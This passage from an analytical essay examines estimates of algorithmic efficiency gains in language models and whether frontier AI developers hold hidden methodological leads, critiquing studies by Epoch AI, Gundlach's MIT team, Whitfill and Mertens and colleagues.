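| Ho and colleagues | Models with capability scores and compute estimates | Fitted equation | 6x | 1x–50x across families |
| MIRI | Models from 2023 to 2025 | Fixed score | 16x median, 57x weighted average | 2x–200x (80%) around an overall guess of 20x |
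| Epoch AI | All training, early 2026 | Judgement | 10x | 2x–50x (80%) |

Ho argues that estimates made in different ways are unlikely to all show several-fold gains by coincidence. Their agreement is some evidence for gains of that size, but the estimates are less independent than they appear in the table. Ho worked on three of them, and Scher used Epoch AI's compute figures. If those figures are systematically wrong for closed models, several of the estimates share the error.

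### One developer at two dates

Comparing two OpenAI models avoids mixing developers. Epoch AI estimates that gpt-oss-20b, an open-weight model OpenAI released in August 2025, took about as much compute to train as GPT-3. OpenAI's *gpt-oss* model card lists 20.9 billion parameters for it, of which 3.6 billion are used for each token. With N as 3.6 billion and C as GPT-3's 3.14 × 10²³ FLOP, the formula C ≈ 6ND gives about 14.5 trillion training tokens, nearly fifty times as many as GPT-3 had.

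The newer model does much better on MMLU, a broad test of knowledge. Epoch AI used the relationship between pretraining compute and MMLU scores in OpenAI's models without reasoning training to estimate roughly how many times more compute an old-style model would have needed to match the newer model's score. The gain came to between 2x and 5x a year. Over the little more than five years between the two releases, that compounds to between about 37x and 4,300x, so the comparison leaves the size of the gain very uncertain.

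OpenAI used some of its private knowledge to make gpt-oss-20b, so the model's score reflects that knowledge even if outsiders don't know the methods. But OpenAI may have kept its best methods out of a model whose architecture anyone can inspect. A commenter on Scher's post suggested that OpenAI could have distilled gpt-oss-20b from a larger model, in which case part of the gain came from compute that nobody counted.

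### How a lag affects the measured rate

Suppose that private efficiency grows by a factor of g each year and that outsiders see it after a lag of L(t) years. The lag can change, so it depends on the date t. What outsiders measure today is the private efficiency of L(t) years ago:

ln(measured efficiency) = ln(g) × (t − L(t))

Its rate of change is:

measured log growth = ln(g) × (1 − L′(t))

L′(t) is the number of years by which the lag lengthens in each calendar year. If the lag is constant, however long, L′(t) is zero and outsiders underestimate the level but not the rate, as in the earlier example of a steady gap. The measured rate is too low only when the lag is lengthening. If companies stopped releasing anything new, the lag would lengthen by one year every year, and measured progress would stop.

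If measured efficiency grew 3x a year while the lag grew evenly from zero to one year over six years, then L′(t) was 1/6 and outsiders saw five-sixths of the private log growth. Since ln(3) / (5/6) ≈ 1.32, private efficiency grew about 3.7x a year. After six years, measured efficiency has risen 729-fold and private efficiency about 2,720-fold, a hidden gap of about 3.7x. This gap equals the private annual growth rate only because the final lag is exactly one year.

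The lag in this example is an assumption. Nobody has measured an average lag for the industry, and the answer changes a good deal with the lag that one assumes:

| Assumed lag over six years | Private rate if outsiders measure 3x a year | Hidden gap at the end |
|---|---|---|
| One year throughout | 3.0x | 3.0x |
| Grows from zero to six months | 3.3x | 1.8x |
| Grows from zero to one year | 3.7x | 3.7x |
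| Grows from zero to two years | 5.2x | 27x |

A shortening lag has the opposite effect. Suppose private efficiency grows 3.7x a year and the lag falls from twelve months to six over one year, perhaps because several engineers change jobs or a company such as DeepSeek publishes good methods. Public efficiency then rises 7.2x in that year. An outsider could easily mistake the faster spread of secrets for faster progress at the frontier.

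Past data could in principle show when the lag began to lengthen, because the measured rate of progress would have dropped. *Algorithmic progress in language models* tested whether progress had changed speed at the start of each year from 2016 to 2020. Progress looked faster after every one of those dates, usually only slightly. That gives no sign of a drop, but the paper describes the test as statistically weak. In the one-year example, the halving time would have gone from 6.3 months to 7.6, a change that is easy to miss when the confidence interval runs from 4.5 to 14.3 months.

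The available figures don't give a reliable estimate of the lag. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)*, a February 2026 essay, puts Amodei's 4x a year next to an estimate of about 3x from open models alone. If 4x were the private rate and 3x the public one, the lag would be lengthening by about 2.5 months a year. But the two figures aren't directly comparable, because the open-model estimate comes from the falling price of running models and Amodei's may include hardware. Both are also rough enough that the true rates could be equal.

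Outsiders learn late when the private rate of progress changes. If methods become public after a constant one-year lag, a company could have doubled its pace nine months ago with no effect yet on public methods. Ho and colleagues tested their index on simulated data and found that it usually took two to three months to detect a doubling in the pace of capability growth. The procedure also raised a false alarm in 38% of simulations with no acceleration. It works only on models that someone has tested, so any delay before release adds to the detection time.

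The formula applies best to estimates from published methods and open models. When a closed model's compute is reliably known, the data also reflect the effect of its secret methods, because its capability is high for the compute it used. The data no longer show this advantage when Epoch AI has to infer the compute from benchmark results, as described earlier.

### Missing compute and unequal developers

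The effect of a missing frontier model depends on where it belongs in the series. OpenAI's o1 is absent from Scher's main data because he had no good compute estimate for it. He acknowledged that it would have been the first model at Grok 3's level and plausibly used less compute. If so, including it would have lowered the starting point of that series and made the decline less steep, so leaving it out exaggerates progress. A model missing from the end of a series has the opposite effect, because compute then seems to have fallen less than it did. Developers have become more secretive over time, so later models are more likely to be missing. On balance, this probably makes the measured rate of progress too low, as Scher's critic also expected.

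Errors in the remaining compute figures bias the fixed-score method in the opposite direction. The method selects the model with the least compute, so an underestimate can set a false record, while an overestimate usually has no effect. Scher's early versions gave about 200x a year because of a few models whose compute figures he later judged wrong.

Parker Whitfill's *Note on Selection Bias in Observational Estimates of Algorithmic Progress* (2025) raises a more serious problem for fitted equations. The equation in *Algorithmic progress in language models* treats every developer as equally efficient at a given date, but developers choose how much compute and data to use partly according to how good their methods are. If developers with better methods also train on more data, the equation attributes the effect of their methods to the data and understates progress over time. If they use less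 data because they can outperform competitors without more, the equation overstates progress.

Whitfill compared values of β, the exponent on data. Experiments that keep the algorithm fixed give about 0.37, while the fitted equation gives about 0.04. The rate of progress is the yearly effect divided by β, so if β is nine times too small, the estimated log growth is nine times too high. A rate of 3x a year is log growth of 1.10. Dividing that by nine gives 0.12, or about 1.13x a year, so nearly all of the measured progress would disappear.

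Whitfill calls this a first-pass argument and says the two values could differ for many other reasons. The original researchers attributed the difference to the scale of the models in their data. His calculation also ignores model size. In simulations with a true rate of 45% a year, the estimate was 16.5% when the correlation between data and the quality of methods was 0.5, and 93% when it was −0.5. These estimates depend on how much he assumed developers differ. He recommends experiments that randomly assign compute or algorithms, or data from cases where a company's compute changed for reasons unrelated to the quality of its methods.

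Secrecy probably makes this problem worse, since treating all developers as equal was a better approximation when they published their methods. Researchers still do this. In *Two AI Metrics Diverged*, Fogelson, Brown and colleagues (2026) ask whether cheap models will eventually match expensive ones, and they give both kinds the same yearly gain from algorithms and data. The simplification may do little harm there, since they prove that the difference on any bounded score vanishes even when one side's effective compute grows faster. In a study of hidden leads, though, it would rule out the differences in algorithmic progress that the study is meant to measure.

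### Compute that nobody counts

Distillation makes some open models look more efficient than public methods would make them. Suppose a company trains a teacher with 5 × 10²⁵ FLOP and uses its outputs to train a small model with 10²⁴ FLOP. If the small model matches an older one that took 10²⁵ FLOP, the usual accounting shows a 10x gain. But a newcomer without access to the teacher would need 5.1 × 10²⁵ FLOP to repeat the whole process, about five times as much as the older model took.

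Scher sees no principled reason to exclude distilled models from a catch-up estimate, since followers will use existing models if they can. Including them is reasonable for predicting when a capability will become cheap, but it makes the gap between private and public methods look smaller than it is. The measured rate also rises as distillation becomes more common, even if methods improve at a steady pace.

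Ho and colleagues excluded the models they could identify as distilled. When they put them back, their estimate fell from about 6x a year to about 5x, so distillation doesn't obviously explain the high rates. But that calculation also added another model family, and companies often don't disclose distillation, so some of the models they didn't exclude may have been distilled too. They give OpenAI's o3 as a possible example, distilled from GPT-4.5.

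Training towards benchmarks also inflates the scores of recent models. Ho and colleagues looked for this by comparing models' capability on two groups of benchmarks, nine for which a leading developer had published results and ten for which none had. Scores on the first group were 0.12 capability units higher. Chance could easily explain that difference, but with k = 0.168 it corresponds to a compute multiplier of 2x, as large as one of Amodei's medium-sized gains. The comparison would also miss any training that raised scores on both groups. Scher's index has a related problem, because it includes tasks that require software tools, and two years earlier almost nobody trained models for such tasks.

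Post-training (all training after pretraining, including reasoning training) causes errors in both directions. *Algorithmic progress in language models* leaves out its benefits, so 3x a year is too low for training as a whole. More recent estimates include at least some of the benefits through benchmark scores but usually omit the compute, which companies rarely disclose. Scher believes that post-training used less than 10% as much compute as pretraining for the vast majority of the models he studied, so counting it would change their estimated efficiency by less than 1.1x. He names Grok 4 as an exception. If a company uses as much compute for post-training as for pretraining, counting only the pretraining compute makes its model look twice as efficient as it is.

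Reasoning models also use more compute each time they answer. Scher used results at their highest reasoning setting, so some of the training compute he counts as saved is instead used when the models answer. According to the Epoch AI essay, a 2025 analysis put the efficiency gain from early reasoning models at roughly 10x on some science and mathematics tests. That gain is real, but a company gets it only once, so treating it as a yearly rate overstates future progress.

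### Where the errors probably lead

Most of these errors lead outsiders to underestimate the size of the gap. A developer can use any public method in addition to its own, which outsiders see late or never. Distillation and benchmark training also make open models look better than they would with public methods alone. The efficiency of a particular closed model is harder to judge, because its developer may also have used a teacher model or a great deal of unreported post-training compute.

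The estimated rate is more likely too high than too low, at least when it is based on benchmark scores from 2023 onwards. A lengthening lag and missing frontier models lower the estimate, while uncounted compute, benchmark training and false records raise it. Whitfill's problem could bias it either way, though his rough comparison of exponents suggests overstatement. Suppose an outsider measures 10x a year over two years, but by the end uncounted compute and benchmark training made new models look four times as efficient as they were. Public efficiency would then have grown 5x a year. The private rate could still have been 10x, but only if the lag lengthened by about 3.6 months every year. After five years at that pace, the lag would have grown by eighteen months and the hidden gap by a factor of about 32, which ought to show in the models the company sells.

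## Experiments and inventories of published techniques

Estimates such as 3x a year combine every change in method and data into one number. Researchers can also measure the gain from each publicly known technique and check whether the gains add up to the estimated total. If they fall short, secret techniques may explain the difference, but the shortfall alone doesn't prove it.

### Putting the old parts back

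In *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, Hans Gundlach and his colleagues, most of them at MIT, tried to explain the 22,000-fold gain in efficiency between 2012 and 2023 implied by *Algorithmic progress in language models*. They trained a Transformer with only 3.6 million parameters, then replaced its modern parts with older ones and measured how much more compute it needed to reach a loss of 5.3. A model of this kind reaches that loss with about 10¹⁵ FLOP.

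Most of the parts made little difference. SwiGLU, a newer version of the simple function inside each layer, gave 1.17x. Rotary encoding, which represents each token's position in the text, gave 1.44x over the 2017 method. Learning-rate schedules, which set the size of each adjustment during training, were within 5% of each other. Larger gains came from rescaling the numbers before each layer instead of after it (1.87x) and from using the optimiser AdamW instead of plain gradient descent (1.87x, which the team later revised to 1.67x).

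The gains also overlapped. When the team put back four old parts at once, the model needed only 1.33x as much compute, not the roughly 3.5x expected from the separate results. They attribute the difference to old parts doing worse in a modern model than in their original one, because the other parts no longer suit them. They also found that the paper introducing a technique usually reports a larger gain than later papers that test it alongside other techniques.

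The team then compared the modern Transformer with an LSTM, the kind of network it replaced in language modelling. At a loss of 5.3, the Transformer was 6.28x more efficient. They took figures for further gains from other people's work: about 2x for mixture of experts, 3x for better datasets and 1.6x for better ways of splitting text into tokens. All the gains together came to about 60x, which left a factor of more than 350 unexplained.

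### Gains that grow with compute

To look for the missing factor, Gundlach's team trained LSTMs and Transformers at eight sizes each, up to 29 million parameters, and tuned the learning rate separately for each design. They fitted the best results with a simple law:

L − 1.9 = a × C^(−α)

L is the loss, C is training compute, and 1.9 is the team's figure for the loss that no model can remove. The exponent α determines how quickly the rest of the loss shrinks as compute grows. If two methods have the same α, the better one has a constant compute multiplier. If the newer method has a larger α, its multiplier grows in proportion to C^(1 − α_old/α_new), so the method is a scale-dependent innovation.

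A Transformer with the old parts and one with the modern parts had nearly the same α, so the post-2017 improvements that the team tested helped about equally at different sizes. The LSTM had a smaller α, so the Transformer's advantage over it grew with scale. That advantage had already reached 26x at a loss of 4.4, which takes between 10¹⁶ and 10¹⁷ FLOP.

Gundlach's team identified a second scale-dependent change by calculation. Developers once followed advice from a 2020 OpenAI paper by Kaplan and others to spend most of any extra compute on larger models. DeepMind's Chinchilla paper showed that they should increase model size and data equally. Assuming DeepMind's formula is correct, the team calculated that the older advice required 3.7 times as much compute for the same performance at the scale they assumed for 2023, and less than 10 times as much for most training runs between 10¹⁶ and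 10²⁴ FLOP.

They then extended the curves to 1.3 × 10²² FLOP, their 2023 scale. A later revision of the paper changed several results:

| | November 2025 version | Revised version |
|---|---|---|
| Modern Transformer over LSTM, loss of 5.3 | 6.28x | 7.9x |
| Modern Transformer over LSTM, loss of 4.4 | 26x | 29x |
| LSTM to early Transformer, at 1.3 × 10²² FLOP | 725x | 352x |
| Chinchilla rebalancing, at 1.3 × 10²² FLOP | 3.7x | 3.7x |
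| All changes together, at 1.3 × 10²² FLOP | 6,930x | 3,360x |

In both versions, everything apart from the two scale-dependent changes contributes only about 2.6x, mostly from mixture of experts. The switch to the Transformer accounts for most of the total.

That large total depends on extending the curves across more than five orders of magnitude. If the Transformer's advantage grows 2.2x with each tenfold increase in compute, five such increases make it about 52 times larger. At 1.9x they make it 25 times larger, and at 2.5x about 98 times. The revised paper gives a range of 485x to 35,860x for the total. The LSTM may also have been trained with poorly chosen settings. Removing one standard setting, dropout, cut the loss of a small LSTM from 6.5 to 5.9, and the team found very little research on how to train large ones. The Transformer results are better supported, because the measured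 exponent, 0.094, falls within the range of 0.092 to 0.106 that another group had found.

The figure of 1.3 × 10²² FLOP comes from a trend across notable models and is well below what the largest developers used in 2023. OpenAI used 24 times as much for GPT-3 in 2020. If the curves continue, frontier developers gained even more from the switch than the table suggests.

Estimates of algorithmic progress depend just as much on the choice of baseline. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* describes a series of identical Transformers with mixture of experts, each trained with more compute than the last. Their efficiency rises 63% a year relative to LSTMs but stays at 2x relative to ordinary Transformers. A researcher using LSTMs as the baseline would record fast algorithmic progress in years when nobody inside or outside a company had invented anything.

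### Smaller tests and longer lists

Josephson's team at the University of Chicago tested individual techniques on a version of GPT-2 cut down to 165 million parameters, about 46 times the size of the model in Gundlach's swaps. Layer normalisation, rotary encoding and FlashAttention together gave a gain of about 3.5x. FlashAttention saves time by moving less data in and out of memory, but it doesn't reduce the amount of arithmetic, so the true gain in training compute may be smaller. The team tested only one model size and relied on published work to judge which techniques improve with scale.

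The 2023 paper on Mamba, a proposed alternative to the Transformer, includes results for an original-style Transformer and an updated one trained on the same data. The gap between the two corresponds to an efficiency gain of roughly 5x over six years, or 1.3x a year. Adding mixture of experts, which the updated model didn't use, would raise the figure somewhat.

Steven Byrnes arrived at a similar rate by combining other people's results in *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)*. He puts the improvement in the core learning method since 2018 at less than 10x, not counting the Transformer itself and well-chosen settings for it. He attributes 2x to 3x to mixture of experts, less than 1.5x to the smaller changes that Gundlach's team tested, and another 2x to techniques the team left out. He gave 3x to 5x in his first version and raised the estimate after readers told him what he had missed.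 Byrnes says he has no experience training language models.

One of those readers objected that recent open models use dozens of techniques that Gundlach's team never tested, and estimated that one of them, the Muon optimiser, gives about a 2x gain on its own. Gundlach replied that his paper covers only the period to mid-2023 and that he thinks the later techniques are important. Beren (2025), in *Most Algorithmic Progress is Data Progress*, also saw signs that new architectures, optimisers and reinforcement learning had started to contribute more than they had between 2022 and 2024. The low totals are therefore better evidence about the years before 2023 than about the years since.

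Most of these tests kept the data fixed, but Dwarkesh Podcast's *Pretraining progress is mostly data* varied both the data and the training recipe. It took an open recipe and a public text dataset for each year from 2019 to 2025, trained small models on combinations of the two with up to 10¹⁹ FLOP, and scored them on ten fairly easy benchmarks. The 2019 recipe was GPT-2's, and the 2019 text came from web pages that Reddit users had linked to and upvoted. The 2025 recipe came from OLMo 2, an open model from the Allen Institute for AI, and the 2025 text was a heavily filtered crawl of the web. Better text gave a 12.0x gain, compared with 3.7x from better recipes.

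Those two gains would multiply to 44x, but the 2025 recipe and the 2025 text together gave only 1.57x a year, or about 15x over six years. Filtering may also matter less for large models, which have the capacity to learn from mediocre text and do worse if a developer discards too much of it. The gain from the recipes may be larger than 3.7x for large models, because many of the changes were meant to keep very large training runs from breaking down, which seldom happens in a run of 10¹⁹ FLOP.

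### The argument from the remainder

Six years of progress at 3x a year comes to 3⁶, or 729x. If known techniques account for 10x, a factor of about 73 remains. Someone who already believes that frontier developers have valuable secrets could easily attribute that remaining factor to them.

The 73x remainder is public progress that the techniques outsiders have tested don't explain. It doesn't measure secrets, because the 3x estimate comes mostly from public information. That estimate rests on 231 models whose developers had disclosed their parameter counts and dataset sizes. GPT-4 could not be included, since OpenAI withheld both, and a method known only inside OpenAI could not have made other developers' models more efficient. The remainder would be 73x whether frontier developers had no secrets at all or had private methods worth another factor of 100.

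The remainder is also extremely uncertain, because errors in the yearly rate compound. The 95% interval for the estimate ran from 1.8x to 6.4x a year. At 1.8x a year, six years of progress comes to 34x, and the known techniques leave only 3.4x unexplained. At 6.4x a year, they leave about 6,900x unexplained.

Several ordinary explanations are worth considering before secret algorithms. Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* suggests that much of the measured gain comes from better data and from a handful of changes that help more as models are scaled up. In Gundlach's example, greater scale alone raises the Transformer's advantage over the LSTM by 63% a year, or about 19x over six years. Dividing 73x by 19 leaves less than 4x to explain. Better text was worth 12x in the small models described above, which would more than cover the rest.

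This account is provisional. The 12x is a gain on benchmark questions and the 3x a year is an improvement in loss, so one can't simply be divided by the other, and the separate gains probably overlap. Over the full period to 2023, the first version of *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* leaves 3.2x of the 22,000x unexplained, and the revised version leaves about 6.5x. At the bottom of the revised range, about 45x would be unexplained, while at the top, the known techniques would account for more than the total progress.

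Remainders based on the newer estimates of 6x or 10x a year are even harder to interpret. Those estimates use benchmark scores, so they include gains from post-training and distillation, often without counting the teacher model's compute. Byrnes's inventory and the others leave out most of these gains. Subtracting a list of pretraining techniques from a rate that includes reasoning training will leave a large remainder even if every developer publishes everything.

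The open project nanochat is a useful check because its methods are all public. In *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)*, Byrnes reports that it matches GPT-2 on a set of reasoning and knowledge tests for about $73 of computing time, whereas GPT-2 cost roughly $43,000 to train in 2019. He suggests that this fall of about 600x in seven years breaks down into 6x from cheaper hardware, 5x from better learning methods, 2.5x from fitting the software to the hardware and 8x from better data. He chose those numbers to fit the total, so the split is only a guess, but none of the 600x depends on hidden methods.

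A case that is harder to explain on this view came up in the comments on Byrnes's essay. DeepMind's Gopher, from 2021, matched two open model families from 2023 on a test of everyday reasoning while using roughly a tenth of their compute, and DeepMind's paper described no technique that obviously explained the difference. Byrnes pointed out that Gopher's training data contained about twenty times as much text from books, but he accepted that DeepMind might instead have had better private know-how. Under either explanation, a list of published techniques would miss this tenfold advantage over public models. If Byrnes is right about the books, most of the advantage came from private data.

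### Public techniques that look worthless

An inventory of papers cannot show which published techniques a developer privately knows to work at scale, and that knowledge can be very valuable when a technique's benefit depends on scale. Suppose a published technique has a compute multiplier of 0.9x at 10¹⁹ FLOP, which makes it slightly harmful, and the multiplier grows 1.5x with each tenfold increase in compute. It reaches 2x at 10²¹ FLOP and about 10x at 10²⁵. A university group that tries the technique only at 10¹⁹ FLOP will drop it, while a frontier developer that tries it at several sizes will see the gain rising and keep it.

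Mixture of experts may be a real, milder example. Gundlach's team treated it as a constant gain of at most 2x. *Notes on Implications of Scale-Dependent Algorithms*, an essay from the research organisation Forethought, cites two later papers that found the gain grew with compute. One estimated it at 7x at 10²² FLOP and the other at 20x at 10²⁰ FLOP. The papers disagree about the size of the effect, since the larger gain is at the smaller scale, so only the finding that the gain grows with compute is reasonably well supported.

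A technique can also lose its value as training runs grow. Forethought cites a paper claiming that filtering the training data helps when compute is scarce, but that not filtering at all is best when there is enough compute. If that is right, a developer could gain an advantage by knowing which popular published technique to abandon.

Researchers can often invent a technique with little compute, even when proving its value at scale takes a lot. *Compute Requirements for Algorithmic Innovation in Frontier AI Models* (Barnett, 2025) lists 36 pretraining innovations used in Meta's Llama 3 and in DeepSeek-V3, and totals the compute used for the experiments in the paper that introduced each one. The experiments in the original Transformer paper took about 4 × 10¹⁹ FLOP. Nine of the innovations needed almost no compute, because they were faster ways of doing the same calculation. Researchers could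 have developed about half of the 36 with no more compute than OpenAI used to train GPT-2.

Barnett counted only the first paper on each innovation and only the experiments that its researchers reported. He notes that checking whether a technique still works at scale may take far more compute, and that only some of the papers did so. He chose the two models because their developers had described them in detail, so his list cannot include anything that OpenAI, Anthropic or Google DeepMind kept secret, a limitation he acknowledges. He also didn't estimate how much each innovation saves. Most of the savings could come from one or two innovations that took a lot of compute to develop, even though half of the 36 took little.

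The compute used for the innovations on his list grew about 2.5x a year, excluding those that needed almost none. If outsiders' compute budgets keep growing at that rate, a group that works at 10¹⁹ FLOP today will take about five years to reach 10²¹, where the hypothetical technique above becomes hard to miss. Forethought similarly argues that if nobody had discovered the Transformer until now, even a badly built version would beat an LSTM so clearly at today's scale that somebody would soon notice.

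A rival frontier developer wouldn't need to wait, because it already has the resources to run the experiment. Josephson points out that these companies consider a test on dozens or hundreds of advanced chips small, and that such tests are probably large enough to reveal most scale-dependent gains. This kind of secret should therefore give frontier developers a longer lead over the public than over each other.

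Scale dependence can also give one developer an efficiency advantage without any secret methods. With the same hypothetical technique, a company training at 10²⁶ FLOP gets a multiplier 2.25 times larger than a company training at 10²⁴ FLOP. An outsider comparing their models' efficiency could mistake the difference for better private methods, even though both companies learned the technique from the same paper.

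## Comparing developers at equal compute

One way to look for private methods is to compare models of the same age and training compute, and see whether some companies' models perform better. Mertens, Fischl-Lanzoni and Thompson (2026), in *Is there "Secret Sauce" in Large Language Model Development?*, did this statistically for 809 language models released between October 2022 and March 2025. Their analysis estimates a separate level of efficiency for each major developer, whereas earlier estimates treated all developers as equally efficient at any given date.

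The researchers use "secret sauce" to mean a developer's lasting efficiency advantage from any source, including good datasets, fine-tuning, teacher models and engineering skill as well as algorithms. The advantage doesn't have to be secret, so a company that publishes everything it does can still have a large one.

### From a coefficient to a compute factor

The researchers measured performance with MMLU-Pro, a harder successor to MMLU, and corrected the scores for lucky guesses. Most of the scores came from a public leaderboard run by Hugging Face, a site that hosts open models. They then fitted this equation:

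ln(y / (1 − y)) = β₀ + β × log₁₀(C) + period + developer + residual

Here y is the score as a fraction and C is training compute, calculated as 6ND. The left-hand side is the log-odds of the score, which is 0 at 50%, about 1.4 at 80% and 2.2 at 90%. Log-odds rise roughly in a straight line with the logarithm of compute, even near the top and bottom of a test, where scores flatten. The period term captures progress that all developers share, and has a separate value for each of three periods of nine to twelve months. Ten companies have their own developer terms, and the rest are divided into three groups by size, with small developers as the baseline. The residual is the part of each model's log-odds that the other terms don't explain.

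The fitted β is 0.789, so ten times the compute adds 0.789 to the log-odds. Any other advantage that adds 0.789 is therefore worth ten times the compute, and in general:

compute factor = 10^(coefficient / 0.789)

DeepSeek's coefficient is 0.282. Dividing it by 0.789 gives 0.357, and 10^0.357 is about 2.3, so a small developer would need about 2.3 times as much compute to match a DeepSeek model of the same period.

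The last period's coefficient, 0.692, converts in the same way to 7.5x of shared progress since the first period. The midpoints of those periods are a little over a year and a half apart, so this is about 3.5x a year, not far from the roughly 3x in *Algorithmic progress in language models*. But the estimate varies widely with the sample. Mertens and colleagues also ran the regression on the 122 models from the ten named companies, and on the smaller and larger halves of that group. Those coefficients convert to 2.2x for all 122 models, 1.7x for the smaller half and 51x for the larger half. The period terms are probably noisy in the full sample too, because the middle period's coefficient is 0.702, slightly higher than the last one's, which would otherwise mean that shared progress stopped in 2024.

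### The ten developers

| Developer | Coefficient | Standard error | Compute factor |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek | 0.282 | 0.224 | 2.3x |
| Meta | 0.535 | 0.278 | 4.8x |
| Google | 0.627 | 0.198 | 6.2x |
| Qwen (Alibaba) | 0.667 | 0.198 | 7.0x |
| Anthropic | 0.740 | 0.663 | 8.7x |
| OpenAI | 0.805 | 0.692 | 10x |
| xAI | 0.890 | 0.745 | 13x |
| 01-AI | 1.071 | 0.159 | 23x |
| Microsoft | 1.407 | 0.086 | 60x |
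| Nvidia | 1.412 | 0.070 | 61x |

The ranking is odd because DeepSeek, whose engineering Amodei praised, comes last, and the top two companies were not known for having the strongest models of the period.

The rows for OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI matter most for hidden leads, and their standard errors are nearly as large as their coefficients. Two standard errors either side of OpenAI's coefficient correspond to factors from about 0.2x to more than 500x, so the regression doesn't establish that OpenAI is more efficient than a small developer, let alone by how much. These companies' models are all very large, so comparing them with small developers' models means extending the compute slope over several powers of ten of compute, and the slope has a standard error of 0.192.

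Much of that error cancels in comparisons between large developers. By the coefficients in the table, xAI is about 1.5 times as efficient as Anthropic, and OpenAI about 1.2 times. The regression on the larger half of the major developers' models has a flatter slope, 0.467, and gives bigger differences, with OpenAI 1.8 times as efficient as Anthropic and four times as efficient as Google. Gaps of 2x to 4x between frontier developers would be very interesting if the underlying compute figures were sound.

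The small standard errors for Microsoft and Nvidia are weaker evidence of precision than they look. The researchers clustered the errors by developer and also gave each developer its own term, so that term's standard error leaves out most of the scatter among the developer's models.

The sample also contains fewer separate training runs than it appears to. On the Hugging Face leaderboard, 211 base models account for 770 of the entries, because people adapt an existing model and upload the result under a new name. For such a variant, the researchers entered the number of tokens used to train the original. A small developer's score may therefore reflect Meta's or Alibaba's pretraining. That would make the small-developer baseline look too strong and understate its gap with the large companies.

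### Guessed compute for closed models

For sixteen models, the researchers took the parameter and token counts from LifeArchitect.AI's *Models Table*, because they knew of no other source for the large proprietary ones. Alan D. Thompson, who keeps the table and is not the Neil Thompson of the MIT study, labels such figures as his own estimates. Mertens and colleagues also warn that the figures are very uncertain. (The table's web page now cites their study to show that MIT trusts it.)

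Some of the estimates have held up. Thompson put Grok-3 at 3 trillion parameters in February 2025, and xAI's chief executive gave the same number that November. But Thompson based his estimate partly on the model's benchmark scores, and this method can make an efficient model look as if it used more compute than it did.

Epoch AI measured this error by using benchmark scores to estimate the compute of models whose compute was already known. The estimates were off by a factor of 2.2 on average. For DeepSeek-V2, an efficient model, the estimate was 4.6 × 10²⁴ FLOP, more than four times the true figure of 1.0 × 10²⁴.

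A second problem is that the *Models Table* lists total parameters for mixture-of-experts models, whereas the formula 6ND should use only the parameters active for each token. The study's entry for DeepSeek-V3 has the same error, although that model's details are public. The *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* (2024) lists 671 billion parameters, of which 37 billion are active, and *Reasoning Beyond Limits* (2025), a survey of recent models, gives the training data as 14.8 trillion tokens. Using all the parameters gives 6.0 × 10²⁵ FLOP, which matches the study's entry of 10^25.8, but using only the active ones gives 3.3 × 10²⁴ FLOP, which is 18 times less.

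The larger figure can't be right, because the survey reports 2.788 million hours on Nvidia's H800 chips, which could have performed at most about 2 × 10²⁵ operations in that time at their peak speed in 8-bit arithmetic.

If the study overstated the compute of all DeepSeek's models 18-fold, the company's true factor would be about 41x instead of 2.3x. The correction must be smaller than that, because some DeepSeek models don't use mixture of experts, and the other coefficients would also change. Even so, DeepSeek probably ranks last in the table more because of how the researchers counted parameters than because of how well the company trains models.

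### GPT-4.5 and the frontier

The study's best-known result is that compute explains 80 to 90% of performance at the frontier. MIT FutureTech's *3 Questions* (2026), a summary from the researchers' own institute, repeats this figure, which depends heavily on one closed model, OpenAI's GPT-4.5. The researchers compared the best model of the first period, Meta's Llama 2 70B, which scored 30.2%, with the best of the last, GPT-4.5, which scored 84.6%. They entered GPT-4.5's training compute as 10^27.6 FLOP, nearly 5,000 times Llama 2's.

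The study's figure for GPT-4.5 is almost certainly too high. As of September 2025, Epoch AI's largest published estimate for any model was about 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP, for Grok 4, which is an eighth of that figure. Epoch AI's *Why GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5* (2025) says GPT-4.5 probably cost slightly less to train than Grok 4. Elsewhere, Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI trained GPT-4.5 on 40,000 to 100,000 Nvidia H100 chips for 90 to 165 days. The top of both ranges, at 40% of the chips' peak 16-bit speed, gives about 5.6 × 10²⁶ FLOP. Even at the chips' full 8-bit speed, the total would be 2.8 × 10²⁷ FLOP, still below the study's figure.

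An eightfold overstatement adds log₁₀(8) × 0.789, or about 0.7, to the part of the log-odds that the regression credits to compute, and takes the same amount from the residual. The effect of correcting it, with the other coefficients held fixed, is:

| Change from Llama 2 70B to GPT-4.5, in log-odds | As published | With GPT-4.5 at 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP |
|---|---|---|
| Compute | +2.9 | +2.2 |
| Shared progress | +0.7 | +0.7 |
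| Developer | +0.3 | +0.3 |
| Residual | −1.3 | −0.6 |
| Total, allowing for rounding | +2.5 | +2.5 |

Compute remains by far the largest contribution after this correction, so the researchers' main conclusion still holds. But the correction changes the result for GPT-4.5. By the published coefficients, the model is about four times less efficient than OpenAI's average for the study, but with the lower compute figure it is about twice as efficient. A hidden advance in GPT-4.5's training could only show up in this residual, and whether the residual is positive or negative depends on a guess about the model's size.

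The conclusion would be even weaker if GPT-4.5 used only 6.4 × 10²⁵ FLOP, as Epoch AI's list of large models estimates, because compute would then contribute about 1.5 of the 2.5. But that estimate comes from benchmark scores, so we can't use it to settle a question about efficiency.

The 80 to 90% figure comes from a different calculation, which splits up each model's whole score instead of the difference between two models' scores. Compute's share was 77% for Llama 2 70B and 88% for GPT-4.5. These shares depend on where the count of compute starts. The published coefficients reproduce both numbers if it starts at about 10¹⁸ FLOP, near the bottom of the range in the data, but give about 52% and 81% if it starts at 10²² FLOP. The difference between two models doesn't depend on a starting point, so it is the better guide.

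Mertens and colleagues repeated the analysis without the sixteen models from LifeArchitect.AI and reported that scaling was still the main source of progress at the frontier. The check is sensible, but it removes most of the evidence about closed developers and leaves DeepSeek-V3, whose compute is overstated 18-fold, as the top model. The published breakdown also contains a mistake, since its parts add up to 1.2, the printed total is 2.5, and the two models' scores imply a change of 1.8.

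With the study's compute figures, scaling contributes 1.5 to that change. With DeepSeek-V3 at 3.3 × 10²⁴ FLOP and the main regression's slope, scaling contributes about 0.5, or roughly a quarter of the improvement. One pair of models is weak evidence, and a new regression with corrected figures would have a different slope. The reversal is still striking, because this check was supposed to show that the result didn't depend on bad compute data. The remaining three-quarters isn't evidence of secret methods, since DeepSeek published a detailed account of how it built the model.

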